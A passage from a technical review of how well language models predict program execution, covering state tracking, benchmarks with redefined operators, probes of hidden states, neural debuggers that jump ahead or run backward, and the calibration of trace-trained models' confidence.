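where k is a vector of length 1 and β is a number, both computed from the current token. For k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, this gives the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps two entries in memory. Earlier versions limited β to at most 1, which rules out such a swap. With the limit raised to 2, DeltaNet learned to track five variables and continued to do so on programs longer than any it had trained on. Neither a transformer of the same size nor DeltaNet with the old limit managed this. The group also found where in the network the tracking happened. Restoring the old limit in one component of layer 12 ruined the predictions, while restoring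 it in any other component of that layer had no effect.

In the shuffling programs, the model's input specifies exactly what each command does. Siems and colleagues point out that with real code this information is often incomplete, because a program may branch on a random number or on hidden data. The same uncertainty arises when a model skips a loop that takes a lot of compute, or works backward from an output to possible inputs. In these cases, the model must assign a probability to each possible state.

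Suppose a program holds the list [a, b] and swaps the two elements with probability 1/2, so each order has probability 1/2. If the program then prints the first element, one order is ruled out and the other should return to probability 1. The correct update sets the probability of the impossible order to zero and divides the remaining probability by its total. A linear update can't do that division. Without it, the total halves with every round of swapping and printing, and after 100 rounds only about 10⁻³⁰ is left. The memory still holds the right proportions for a while, but eventually the numbers become too small to store accurately. So an architecture can be very good at tracking a definite state but poor at tracking a probability distribution over states.

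### When plus means minus

All of these tests used Python's ordinary rules, so a model could do well either by applying those rules or by recalling what similar-looking code usually does. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two explanations in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, using a benchmark called PLSemanticsBench. They wrote the rules of a small C-like language in formal notation, put them in the prompt, and then changed the rules.

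In one version, pairs of operators exchange meanings. Plus becomes minus, multiplication becomes division, "greater than" becomes "less than", and so on. The effect can be drastic, as in this program:

```c
s = 0; i = 4;
while (i > 0) {
    s = s + i;
    i = i - 1;
}
```

Normally `s` ends at 10. Under the swapped rules, `i > 0` means that `i` is less than zero, so the loop never starts and `s` stays at 0. A model that applies the swap to plus and minus but not to the comparison will predict that `i` grows forever.

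The other version replaces operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which hardly occurs in training data. The prompt defines each letter, and the program runs exactly as before.

Eleven models had to predict the final value of every variable. For six of them, the table shows the percentage of 162 human-written programs (median length 19 lines) for which the model got every value right. GPT-4o-mini wrote out its reasoning on request, and the other five are reasoning models.

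| Model | No rules given | Standard rules | Swapped operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| DS-Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Thimmaiah and colleagues report drops of up to 40 to 60 points, though some in the table are larger. For every model here except Gemini, swapped operators lowered scores far more than unfamiliar symbols did. A plus sign pulls the model toward addition even when the prompt redefines it, whereas an unfamiliar symbol has no prior meaning to interfere with the prompt's definition. Written reasoning didn't help with swapped operators. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score under the standard rules from 24% to 65%, but its score with swapped operators fell from 6% to 3%.

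The group considered two other explanations. The models might not have understood the formal notation, but most models matched rules to descriptions almost perfectly in a multiple-choice test. The rare letters might have caused the failures because the tokenizer splits them into several pieces, but the pattern of failures stayed the same when the group made every symbol a single token.

The notation used for the rules still affected accuracy. The table uses a fine-grained format in which each rule covers one tiny operation. With a coarser format called K, QwQ 32B got 71% of the swapped programs right instead of 7%, on the same programs with the same changed meanings. Its 7% therefore doesn't measure a fixed inability to depart from the usual meanings. o3-mini did worse with K, dropping from 63% to 41%.

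Gemini 2.5 Pro can follow changed rules almost perfectly when programs are short. On 165 much larger randomly generated programs, with a median of 794 lines, its accuracy was 69% under the standard rules. With swapped operators, it fell to 39% in the fine-grained format and 26% in K. A prediction counted as correct only if every variable was right. In the fine-grained format, 71% of individual values were still right after the swap. Swapping comparisons also makes programs take different branches, so the swapped runs may be harder or easier than the originals. Using unfamiliar symbols instead keeps the branches the same, and it lowered Gemini's accuracy by 20 to 22 points.

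The hardest task was to write the complete trace, including every rule used and every state. Only four of the eleven models wrote a fully correct trace for any of the short programs, and the best score was 35%. Gemini did no worse on this task with changed rules than with standard ones, so its main obstacle was the length and detail of the trace.

These are general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier, and CWM is not among them. For most of them, it isn't publicly known whether their training included execution traces. There is little reason to expect trace training to help with changed rules. It might even strengthen a model's habit of treating a plus sign between numbers as addition, since that is what it means in nearly all ordinary traces.

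Changed meanings aren't confined to artificial tests. Many languages let programmers redefine operators, and the benchmark's creators give a Python example:

```python
class X:
    def __init__(self, v):
        self.v = v
    def __add__(self, other):
        return X(self.v - other.v)
```

With this class, `(X(10) + X(3)).v` is 7.

### What a model's hidden states contain

A model that fails under new rules may still do more than recall surface patterns when the rules are familiar. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, looked for program states inside a model trained without any traces.

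A transformer with 350 million parameters was trained from scratch on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Each program had six to ten commands, which moved the robot forward, turned it left or right, or made it put down or pick up a marker. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the five resulting grids, but none of the grids in between. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of 10,000 new sets of grids.

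Jin and Rinard then trained probes (small separate classifiers) on the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally at each token. Each probe predicted which way the robot was facing, how far it had moved from its starting point, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. On a combined score for the three features, the simplest probe reached 63% and the largest 82%. In the second half of training, these scores and the model's ability to write correct programs rose closely together.

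A probe could score well even if the hidden states held only a list of the commands so far, because it might learn to execute the list itself. To check this, Jin and Rinard ran the same programs with different meanings for the commands, then trained new probes to predict the resulting program states from the original hidden states. If the hidden states contained only a list of commands, the new meanings should have been about as easy for a probe to learn as the old ones.

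| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | Meanings of all five commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The original meanings gave the best score every time, but each control has a weakness. Swapping left and right mostly mirrors the robot's path, so a probe can derive the new state from the old one, which keeps the gap small. Changing all five commands produces a larger gap, but it also makes the task harder, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. In the original language, the two marker commands leave the robot's position and direction alone, while under the new meanings every command moves or turns it. The change in the left–right gap during training is more convincing. The gap was close to zero early on, when the model kept writing the same few programs,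 and widened as the model learned to write correct ones.

Every training program had at least six commands, so the training data never showed the result of a shorter program for the model to memorize. The largest probe still identified the direction in 89% of cases after one command and 87% after five. Its accuracy for position fell from 93% to 75%, as one would expect if the model works out the state step by step and sometimes makes mistakes.

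Jin and Rinard also replaced all the result grids with empty ones, which never appeared in training. The largest probe still identified the robot's state one command back 82.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% with the normal grids. However, a probe for the states produced by swapping left and right did equally well, so this result is weaker evidence that the hidden states contained the true state.

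The Karel programs had no loops or conditions, and three features of a robot are far simpler than the variables of a real program. The probes also show only that the hidden states contain information about those features. Jin and Rinard did not alter the hidden states to see whether the model's output would change, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses that information.

### Code unlike the training data

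Training may teach a model one set of rules that it can apply to new programs but has trouble replacing, which would explain the results for both the Karel model and the models in PLSemanticsBench. If so, there is some reason to expect a model to work out the states of a program that combines known operations in a new order, though with more errors as the run or the strings get longer. But when an ordinary-looking program gives a known symbol a new meaning, the model is likely to produce the result that the symbol's usual meaning would give.

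The second kind of error is harder to notice because the wrong answer looks like a right one. Checking the model's confidence may not help either, since a probability near 1 for the sum is well calibrated on ordinary code but badly wrong for the class `X`. None of these experiments reports how confident the models were when they made such mistakes.

The results with unfamiliar symbols suggest that, before asking a model about code that redefines an operator, a programmer could replace the operator with a neutrally named function, so that `x + y` becomes `combine(x, y)`. The program behaves the same, but the model can no longer rely on the operator's usual meaning. If the model's answers for the two versions differ, at least one answer is wrong.

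## Neural debuggers: jumping ahead and running backwards

A CWM trace covers every executed line, so the model can exhaust its tokens or lose its place in the code on a long run. Programmers use a debugger, which pauses a program at chosen points and shows its variables, so they rarely follow a run line by line. *CWM* proposed a "neural debugger" that could jump to later lines and infer which inputs lead to a given state. In March 2026 Beck and colleagues, all of whom had worked on CWM, described a first version.

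### From a trace to a tree of calls

In this program, `main` calls `add`:

```python
def add(a, b):
    c = a + b
    return c

def main():
    t = add(2, 3)
    return t * 10
```

A run of `main()` passes through eight states. Beck and colleagues arrange them in a tree, placing the states of a called function below the line that called it. The listing uses indentation to show the tree and gives only new or changed values.

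```text
1  call      main
2  line      t = add(2, 3)
3      call      add              a=2, b=3
4      line      c = a + b
5      line      return c         c=5
6      return    return c         value 5
7  line      return t * 10        t=5
8  return    return t * 10        value 50
```

Each debugger command is a rule for moving through the tree. The last two columns show where each command leads from state 2 (in `main`) and from state 4 (in `add`).

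| Command | Goes to | From 2 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `step_into` | the next state in the trace | 3 | 5 |
| `step_over` | the next state at the same level, or one level up if there is none | 7 | 5 |
| `step_return` | the return of the current function | 8 | 6 |
| `breakpoint`, with the line `return t * 10` | the next state at that line, on any level | 7 | 7 |
| `continue` | the end of the program | exit code | exit code |

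Repeating `step_into` reproduces the original trace. If the program never reaches the line named in a `breakpoint` command, the correct answer is the exit code, as it is for `continue`.

A neural debugger receives commands from a user or a coding agent and writes only the state each command leads to, whereas CWM also writes each line it executes. After `step_over` in state 2, the debugger has to give t = 5 without writing any of the steps inside `add`. That command skips four states here, but it would skip a million if `add` contained a long enough loop. The debugger has to work out how far away its target is, unlike the Line-n model from the Execution Tuning experiments, which was told how many lines to skip and never had to skip more than ten.

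*CWM* envisaged such jumps "in constant time", but this can't work for every program because a transformer does only a fixed amount of computation in each pass. It writes the new state one token per pass, so the number of passes depends on the size of the state rather than the length of the run. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a transformer of fixed depth can't keep track of state over an ever-growing number of lines of code, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. A long jump can still succeed if there is a shortcut. For example, a model that knew the formula 2ⁿ − n − 1 could skip the loop in the earlier function `f`.

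### Training and forward accuracy

Beck and colleagues reused CWM's traces of single functions and repositories. A program walked through each tree with randomly chosen commands and recorded the states it reached. Only about a fifth of the commands were jumps (`step_return`, `breakpoint` or `continue`), according to the published probabilities, because more frequent jumps would have made the recordings very short. This produced about 115 billion tokens, including recordings that run backward. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter CWM on 50 billion tokens and trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 50 or 150 billion tokens.

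To measure accuracy, they cut off 800 held-out recordings after each kind of command and compared the model's next state with the real one. The 32B model got more than 90% of states exactly right for each of `step_into`, `step_over`, `step_return` and `breakpoint`. Trained on the same 50 billion tokens, the small model scored about 5 points lower on steps and more than 15 points lower on jumps, but longer training narrowed both gaps considerably. The models rarely got the next source line wrong. Most errors were in the values of variables, especially after jumps.

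CRUXEval is a harder test of jumping because the model has to predict a function's output from its arguments in one step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with input prediction in the last column.

| Model | Training tokens | Output, `step_return` | Output, `breakpoint` | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | 50 billion | 34.4 | 44.9 | 40.7 |
| 1.8B | 150 billion | 48.0 | 57.7 | 53.6 |
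| 32B | 50 billion | 77.9 | 83.2 | 66.5 |

The fine-tuned model scores 83.2%, close to CWM's 87.7% with full traces and far above CWM's 58.1% with one-step predictions. On functions this short, a model can apparently learn to do internally much of the computation it would otherwise write out in a trace.

Beck and colleagues think `breakpoint` did better than `step_return` because the command names the return line, so the model doesn't have to find it. The tasks may also differ in difficulty, because a breakpoint stops just before its line runs. At `return c`, the variable c already holds the answer, but at `return t * 10`, the state contains t = 5 and the multiplication hasn't run yet. The group says it built its prompts so that the target state contained the output, but the published example returns a plain variable, so it doesn't show how the group handled functions that end in a calculation.

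### Longer jumps

The group also varied the length of the final jump by inserting ordinary steps before it, with the correct states filled in. The model had to skip anything from a single state to the whole function. Accuracy fell as the skipped share of the run grew, and it fell faster for the small models. Part of the advantage of short jumps may come from the correct states already in the prompt. The experiment also measures distance as a fraction of the run, and CRUXEval runs have only about ten lines, so it provides little evidence about jumps over thousands of lines.

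*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* tests general-purpose models on a similar task over longer runs. The models must predict the values of several variables at a fixed point inside a loop or just after it, much like reading them at a breakpoint. In one task, the loop runs 1,002 times, and the model has to give the values of three variables just before pass 502. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model tested, got 65.5% of the states inside loops and 63.5% of those after loops right. With reasoning at the minimum, it got 7.8% and 12.6%, which shows how much a strong model relies on written reasoning to reach a distant state. None of these models had been trained as debuggers, so the low scores don't show what training on jumps could achieve.

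Beck and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty could indicate when a jump is safe, but they didn't test this. Line-n did choose its jumps by confidence, with mixed results.

### Exit codes and infinite loops

After `continue`, the model gives one of three exit codes: "normal", "error" for an uncaught exception, or "never" for an infinite loop. Each code is a single token, so the model's probability for each outcome is easy to read. These probabilities would be useful to someone deciding whether to run an unfamiliar program, but the published accuracy figures cover only the other four commands.

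The meaning of "never" also depends on how the group labeled its training data, since a finite trace usually can't show that a program never stops. If the group labeled programs using a time limit, the model would learn to predict which programs exceed it, including slow ones that eventually stop. A 90% probability of "never" could then be well calibrated for timeouts but far too high for infinite loops.

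### Would a coding agent use one?

Beck and colleagues hope coding agents will use neural debuggers to test ideas, including on code that can't be run because part of it is missing. They haven't tried this yet. Their models handle only Python and must write every object as text, which becomes impractical for large data structures.

A simulated debugger may add little for short programs that can be run. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) planted 610 single-line faults in solutions to programming exercises and also rewrote the faulty programs to make them less familiar. Agents based on three current models found between 96.7% and 99.9% of the faults by reading the code. When the agents could also run the program or step through it in a real debugger, they used the debugger in at most 6.2% of attempts on the rewritten programs and ran the program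 much more often. The original solutions were typically 8 to 19 lines long, so the result may not apply to large projects. It suggests that neural debuggers will be most useful where running the code is impossible, slow or dangerous, although their predictions are also hard to check in those cases.

### Running a program backward

Some ordinary debuggers can step backward, but only through a run they have recorded. A neural debugger can start from any state and predict what might have come before it. To train the model to do this, Beck and colleagues reversed the order of the states in each tree. The model can step backward into a function through its return, or step backward over the call. Another command, `inv_step_call`, jumps from a function's return to its arguments, but there are no backward breakpoints.

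Running a program backward is often ambiguous. Suppose the model is given only the function `add`, the returned value 5, and the fact that a and b are non-negative integers. Six inputs are possible: (0, 5), (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 1) and (5, 0). If all six were equally likely to begin with, the model should give each a probability of 1/6. More computation can't narrow them down, because the output doesn't show which input produced it. By contrast, a long enough calculation removes any uncertainty about what `f(1000)` returns.

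Exact-match scoring counts the model's answer as correct only if it matches the input used in the recorded run. The table compares three hypothetical models on many such runs, in which the six inputs occur equally often.

| Model's answers | One answer matches the recorded input | At least one of ten matches | One answer is a valid input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 for each of the six valid pairs | 17% | 84% | 100% |
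| Always (2, 3) | 17% | 17% | 100% |
| Any pair of numbers from 0 to 5, all equally likely | 3% | 25% | 17% |

The first model has the correct distribution, yet its single answers match only 17% of the time, no more often than those of a model that always answers (2, 3). Running the function to check whether an answer is valid doesn't distinguish the two models either. Scoring ten answers together does, but it favors models that spread probability too evenly. If (2, 3) were three times as common as each of the other pairs, its correct probability would be 3/8, or 37.5%. The model with the best chance of a match in ten tries would give it only about 25%, because repeating an answer doesn't improve that chance.

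The two ways of scoring single answers give very different results. On CRUXEval, the 32B model's answer matched the recorded input in 23.1% of cases, but 66.5% of its answers produced the right output. For the 1.8B model with longer training, the figures were 17.7% and 53.6%. Exact match is fair when only one input could have produced the output, as in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026), which has models work backward through lossless compression programs.

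### Which distribution training aims for

There is a good theoretical reason to expect training on reversed traces to push a model toward the right distribution. Le, Baydin and Wood (2016), in *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming*, trained networks to infer a program's hidden random choices x from its output y. Let p(x | y) be the true distribution and q(x | y) the network's. Their objective can be written in two ways:

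E[D(p(x | y) ‖ q(x | y))] = E[−log q(x | y)] + constant.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is zero only when the two are equal. The left side averages it over outputs. The right side is the usual cross-entropy training loss, averaged over runs of the program, plus a term that q can't affect. Lowering this loss therefore brings q closer to p on average, even though each training example shows only one input.

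But p depends on the process that produced the inputs, such as the fuzzing behind CWM's function traces. If that process produces (2, 3) three times as often as each of the other pairs, a perfectly trained model will give it a probability of 3/8. That is correct for another input from the same process, but it may be wrong for a programmer who wants to know which input made a real system fail.

Beck and colleagues say their models sample from the distribution over earlier states, but they don't test whether that distribution is right. Their main scores use a single answer, built by taking the most likely token at each step. When they drew several samples, they checked whether any matched the recorded state. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, so a model that correctly gave (2, 3) a probability of 37.5% would produce it about 56% of the time.

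A test from *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018), developed for a different kind of inference program, can check whether the model samples from the right distribution. For `add`, a tester would draw a and b from the process that generated the training inputs, run the function, and have the model propose nine values of a that fit the result. The tester would then rank the true value among the nine, breaking ties at random. If the model samples from the right distribution, each of the ten possible ranks comes up equally often over many trials. If its samples are too tightly bunched, the true value ranks first or last too often.

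## Whether trace training yields calibrated probabilities

To check whether a model's forward predictions are calibrated, a tester needs the probability the model assigns to each program's output, across many programs. This probability is harder to get when the model writes a trace before it answers.

### Adding up over traces

This function has one step that is easy to misread:

```python
def k(s):
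    t = s.rstrip("ab")
    return len(t) * 10
```

`rstrip("ab")` removes every "a" and "b" from the end of the string, in any order. For the input "xbaab" that leaves "x", so the function returns 10. A reader who thinks `rstrip` removes only the exact ending "ab" gets "xba" and an answer of 30.

Suppose a model gives 70% to "x" and 30% to "xba" when it writes the value of `t`. It then finishes the calculation from whichever string it wrote with 99% confidence. The probability it assigns to an answer is a sum over all the traces it could have written:

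P(answer) = Σ P(trace) × P(answer given trace).

For 10 this comes to 0.7 × 0.99, or about 0.69, and for 30, 0.3 × 0.99, or about 0.30. But the last token has a probability of 0.99 in both cases, even when the model has written "xba" and is about to give the wrong answer. This probability is conditional on the trace already written, so it doesn't account for the one uncertain step.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in prose reasoning. Their model answered questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and was right 63% of the time. When they measured the model's confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, confidence and accuracy differed by 36 points. Claiming 100% confidence every time would have given a gap of 37 points. They explain that the model usually commits to an answer while it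 reasons, which inflates the probability of the answer it then writes.

Repeated sampling avoids this problem. If the model writes ten separate traces for `k("xbaab")`, about seven should end in 10. The standard error of that share is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or 0.14, so five or nine would be unremarkable. With 100 traces it falls to 0.05. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines confidence as the share of samples in the largest group of matching answers. This method suits program outputs because software can compare them exactly. For code that models write, however, *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) found exact-match voting useless and had to score how similar the programs were.

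The samples have to come from the model's unaltered distribution. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 raises the probability of "x" from 70% to 80%, and a model that always takes the most likely token outputs 10 every time.

Traces in a fixed format also allow two shortcuts. Multiplying the probabilities of all tokens in one trace gives the probability of that trace, which is a lower bound on the probability of its answer. The bound is often close because few correct outputs come from faulty traces (about 3% of the CRUXEval functions in the full-scratchpad experiment). A tester can also branch at the doubtful step, completing one trace from "x" and one from "xba", then weighting the two results by 0.7 and 0.3. Both shortcuts are harder with prose because the same calculation can be worded in many ways and, as *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes,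 reasoning text has no clean boundaries between steps.

### Multiplying the accuracy of single steps

A common estimate of accuracy on long runs assumes that each step is right with the same probability, independently of the others. If a is the accuracy per step and n the number of steps, the whole run is right with probability aⁿ. The results of Rahmani and of Armengol-Estapé and colleagues can be used to test this rule.

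| Model and test | Accuracy per step | Steps | Predicted by the rule | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line-1, CRUXEval | 96.3% | 8.3 | 73% | 73.3% |
| Instruction-1, CRUXEval | 98.8% | 38.8 | 63% | 73.5% |
| Full scratchpad, CRUXEval | 86.4% | 10.8 | 21% | 78.7% |
| Line-1, MBPP subset | 96.3% (from CRUXEval) | 73.8 | 6% | 73.1% |
| CWM, five nested string functions | 95.3% | 5 | 79% | 25% |

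The close match in the first row is probably partly luck, because two errors may have roughly canceled. The average of 8.3 lines seems to count only the runs that Line-1 got right. The failed runs were probably longer, so including them would lower the prediction. But runs differ in length, and averaging the predictions for short and long runs gives a higher figure than predicting from the average length.

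The rule also depends on how the mistakes are spread. At Line-1's error rate, 100 runs of ten steps each would contain 37 mistakes. If each mistake falls in a different run, 63 runs are correct, but if the mistakes are packed into as few runs as possible, 96 are. Per-step accuracy alone can't narrow that range. The rule can be far off when mistakes cluster in a few runs, as they do with the full scratchpad.

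For the string functions, the rule is wrong in the other direction, because the 95.3% comes from single calls to the functions CWM handled best, while later calls in a chain receive harder strings.

In the exact version of the rule, the probability that a run is right equals the probability that step 1 is right, times the probability that step 2 is right given a correct step 1, and so on. The calculation goes wrong only when one average replaces these different factors. A model's probabilities can differ from step to step, so their product could be a good estimate. Training encourages a good estimate to some extent, because the loss on a whole trace is minus the logarithm of that product.

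Small errors in each step's probability compound over a trace. Suppose a model is 99% confident at every step but right only 97% of the time. It would give a 30-step trace a probability of 74%, but only 40% of such traces would be right. On single steps the gap is only two percentage points, so the model would appear well calibrated if it were tested one step at a time.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

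The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Suppose a model predicts the outputs of 100 functions:

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 (80%) | 0.15 |
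| 0.70 | 20 | 14 (70%) | 0 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 10 (50%) | 0.10 |

Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.11.

The Brier score is the average of (q − c)², where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A prediction with 0.95 confidence has a squared error of 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. Like cross-entropy, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

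A third measure, AUROC, measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The next table shows all three measures for the same 100 answers with different stated confidences.

| Stated confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40, as before | 0.11 | 0.204 | 0.64 |
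| Corrected to 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.64 |
| 0.72 for every answer | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |

The last row has a perfect ECE, although its confidences don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, warn of this problem and use the Brier skill score, which compares a model with one that always gives the overall accuracy as its confidence. A score of 0 means no improvement over that constant, and 1 is perfect. The original confidences score −0.01 and the corrected ones 0.07.

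ECE and the Brier score can also disagree on real data. In *When to Answer and When to Defer*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) applied Platt scaling to confidence scores for programs written by CodeLlama 7B. Platt scaling fits a two-parameter curve that maps raw confidence to observed accuracy. After scaling, ECE improved from 0.108 to 0.062, but the Brier score worsened from 0.220 to 0.248.

Confidence scores can also rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. In the HotpotQA experiment, the answer's token probabilities had the highest AUROC of all the methods tested, 0.72, but were 36 points too high on average. They evidently still reflected some of the model's earlier uncertainty, but only as small differences between values that were all far too high.

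### What right-or-wrong rewards do to confidence

Reinforcement learning for math and code usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model meets many questions of one kind, where the first of two possible answers is right 70% of the time and the model can't tell the cases apart. If it gives the first answer with probability q, its average reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

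which is highest at q = 1. Cross-entropy is lowest at q = 0.7. So training on traces pushes the model to spread its samples in the right proportions, while training on rewards pushes it to give the same answer every time. After enough of the latter, ten samples out of ten may agree on an answer that is wrong in 30% of cases. Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, keep these two things apart: consistency is stability across several outputs, and confidence is how strongly the signals point to one output being correct.

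This matters for CWM, which went through reinforcement learning after its trace training. The rewards never depended on traces, and its accuracy with traces barely changed. Reinforcement learning may therefore have harmed the calibration of its traces less than that of its prose, though nobody appears to have checked.

Right-or-wrong rewards also don't depend on the confidence that a model states in words. On HotpotQA, the model that Damani and colleagues trained with such rewards had 63% accuracy, an ECE and Brier score of 0.37, and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed 100% confidence would get the same scores. The trained model's ECE had fallen from 0.53 before training because it had become more accurate. On six datasets it hadn't trained on, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

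Their remedy, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence q after its answer and adds a Brier term to the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)².

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states probability q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer with the largest p and stating that probability. In the earlier example, the first answer earns 0.49 on average and the second earns 0.09.

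Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier term. With a logarithmic score, the model would earn more from a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 (a reward of 0) than from an answer with a 50% chance of being right (−0.19 on average).

Damani and colleagues note that an answer is either right or wrong, so the probability p reflects the model's limited information or computation. The same is true when a model predicts a program's output.

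RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA and from 0.26 to 0.10 on math, and accuracy fell by less than one point in each case. On datasets unlike the training data, the HotpotQA model's ECE was still 0.21, and the model sometimes gave contradictory answers probabilities that added up to more than 1. This violates one of the modest standards that Garrabrant and colleagues set for logical uncertainty. The shares of samples that give each answer always sum to 1, but RLCR doesn't make those shares calibrated. Its reward, too, is highest when the model always gives the likeliest answer, so only the stated probability reflects the model's uncertainty.

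### What studies of code models have measured

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested such rewards on code by training Qwen3-8B to write programs and state how likely each was to be correct.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0.418 | 0.395 |
| Code, right-or-wrong reward | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.205 |
| Code, RLCR | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.146 |
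| Math, right-or-wrong reward | 49.5% | 0.315 | 0.308 |
| Math, RLCR | 50.2% | 0.228 | 0.229 |

Right-or-wrong training on code reduced the calibration error here, and only about half of the reduction came from higher accuracy. So this kind of training doesn't always make stated confidence worse, at least when the model starts out very overconfident. RLCR did much better on calibration but lost about three points of accuracy. Little of the improvement in calibration carried over from math to code. On code, RLCR trained on math scored only slightly better than a model that states 50% for everything, which has a Brier score of 0.25.

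Fan and colleagues also found that models' stated confidences cluster at a few values, which are the same for correct and incorrect programs. Their method, CREDO, reserves one token for high confidence and one for low, and measures the model's confidence by the probability of the first relative to the second. This gives a continuous number that training can adjust directly. On the half of the code problems where the model was most confident, 88.5% of its programs were correct, compared with 79.7% after right-or-wrong training. The same two tokens could be placed after a predicted trace to measure the model's confidence in it.

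Most other measurements from 2025 and 2026 also concern code that a model has written. *Confidence Comes from Experience* reports ECEs between 0.055 and 0.257 for the stated confidence of four models on LiveCodeBench problems. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), which covers edits to existing code, reports ECEs from 0.10 to 0.28 for CodeLlama 70B, depending on how confidence was calculated and what counted as a correct revision. Gros and Devanbu tried to predict which lines of a generated program would need changing. Their best probes, which read the hidden states of a small second model, had a Brier skill score of about 0.2.

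*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) covers 36,000 programs that three models wrote for 100 security-related tasks. The models were often overconfident. They were better at judging whether their code was secure than whether it worked, and Siddiq and colleagues suggest that this may be because whether code works depends on complex execution behavior. If that is right, training on traces might help, but the study included no model known to have had such training, so it doesn't test the idea.

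Running the code gives a different kind of evidence. In *Code-MUE*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026) sample several programs for one request, run them on generated inputs, and measure how much their behavior differs. The resulting uncertainty score had a rank correlation with correctness of up to −0.98. This result is again about ranking, and Ren and colleagues treat calibration as a separate problem. The method also requires execution, so it can't help someone who has to judge code before running it.

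None of these figures can substitute for calibration measured on output prediction. A written program can be wrong because the request was ambiguous, but output prediction doesn't have this problem because a program and its input fully determine the output. The same model's calibration can also vary greatly between tasks. Rathnasuriya and Yang report an ECE of 0.223 for DeepSeek-Coder 7B on programs it wrote, and 0.029 when it had to predict whether given code was defective. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration either. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models on multiple-choice questions outside programming, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

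As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the ECE or Brier score of a trace-trained model's output predictions for ordinary deterministic programs. Measurements on concurrent Go programs concern a different case, in which the next step is random. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues report NLL but not how often predictions at a given probability are right. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* collected one response per task, so it does not measure confidence. *MLE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict what machine learning programs will print. The model's predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for DeepSeek, the best of the models that were only prompted, but these figures measure accuracy, not calibration. An earlier study of reasoning models, *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), left out code because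 most models struggled to give code and a confidence together.

So there is a theoretical reason to expect reasonable calibration on programs like those in the training data, and no direct test of it.

### A way to measure it

The missing measurement would not be difficult. CWM's weights are public, and it needs about 500 tokens to predict a CRUXEval output with a trace. Twenty traces for each of the 800 functions come to roughly eight million tokens. A suitable procedure would be:

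1. Choose deterministic programs that the model hasn't trained on, run them, and record the outputs.
2. Have the model write 20 traces for each program and input, at a temperature of 1.
3. Group the first ten by their final output and take the most common output as the model's answer. The share of the other ten that give the same output is its confidence.
4. Sort the answers into bins by confidence and calculate the ECE, the Brier score and the Brier skill score.
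5. Repeat step 4 separately for short and long runs, and for strings and other types of data.

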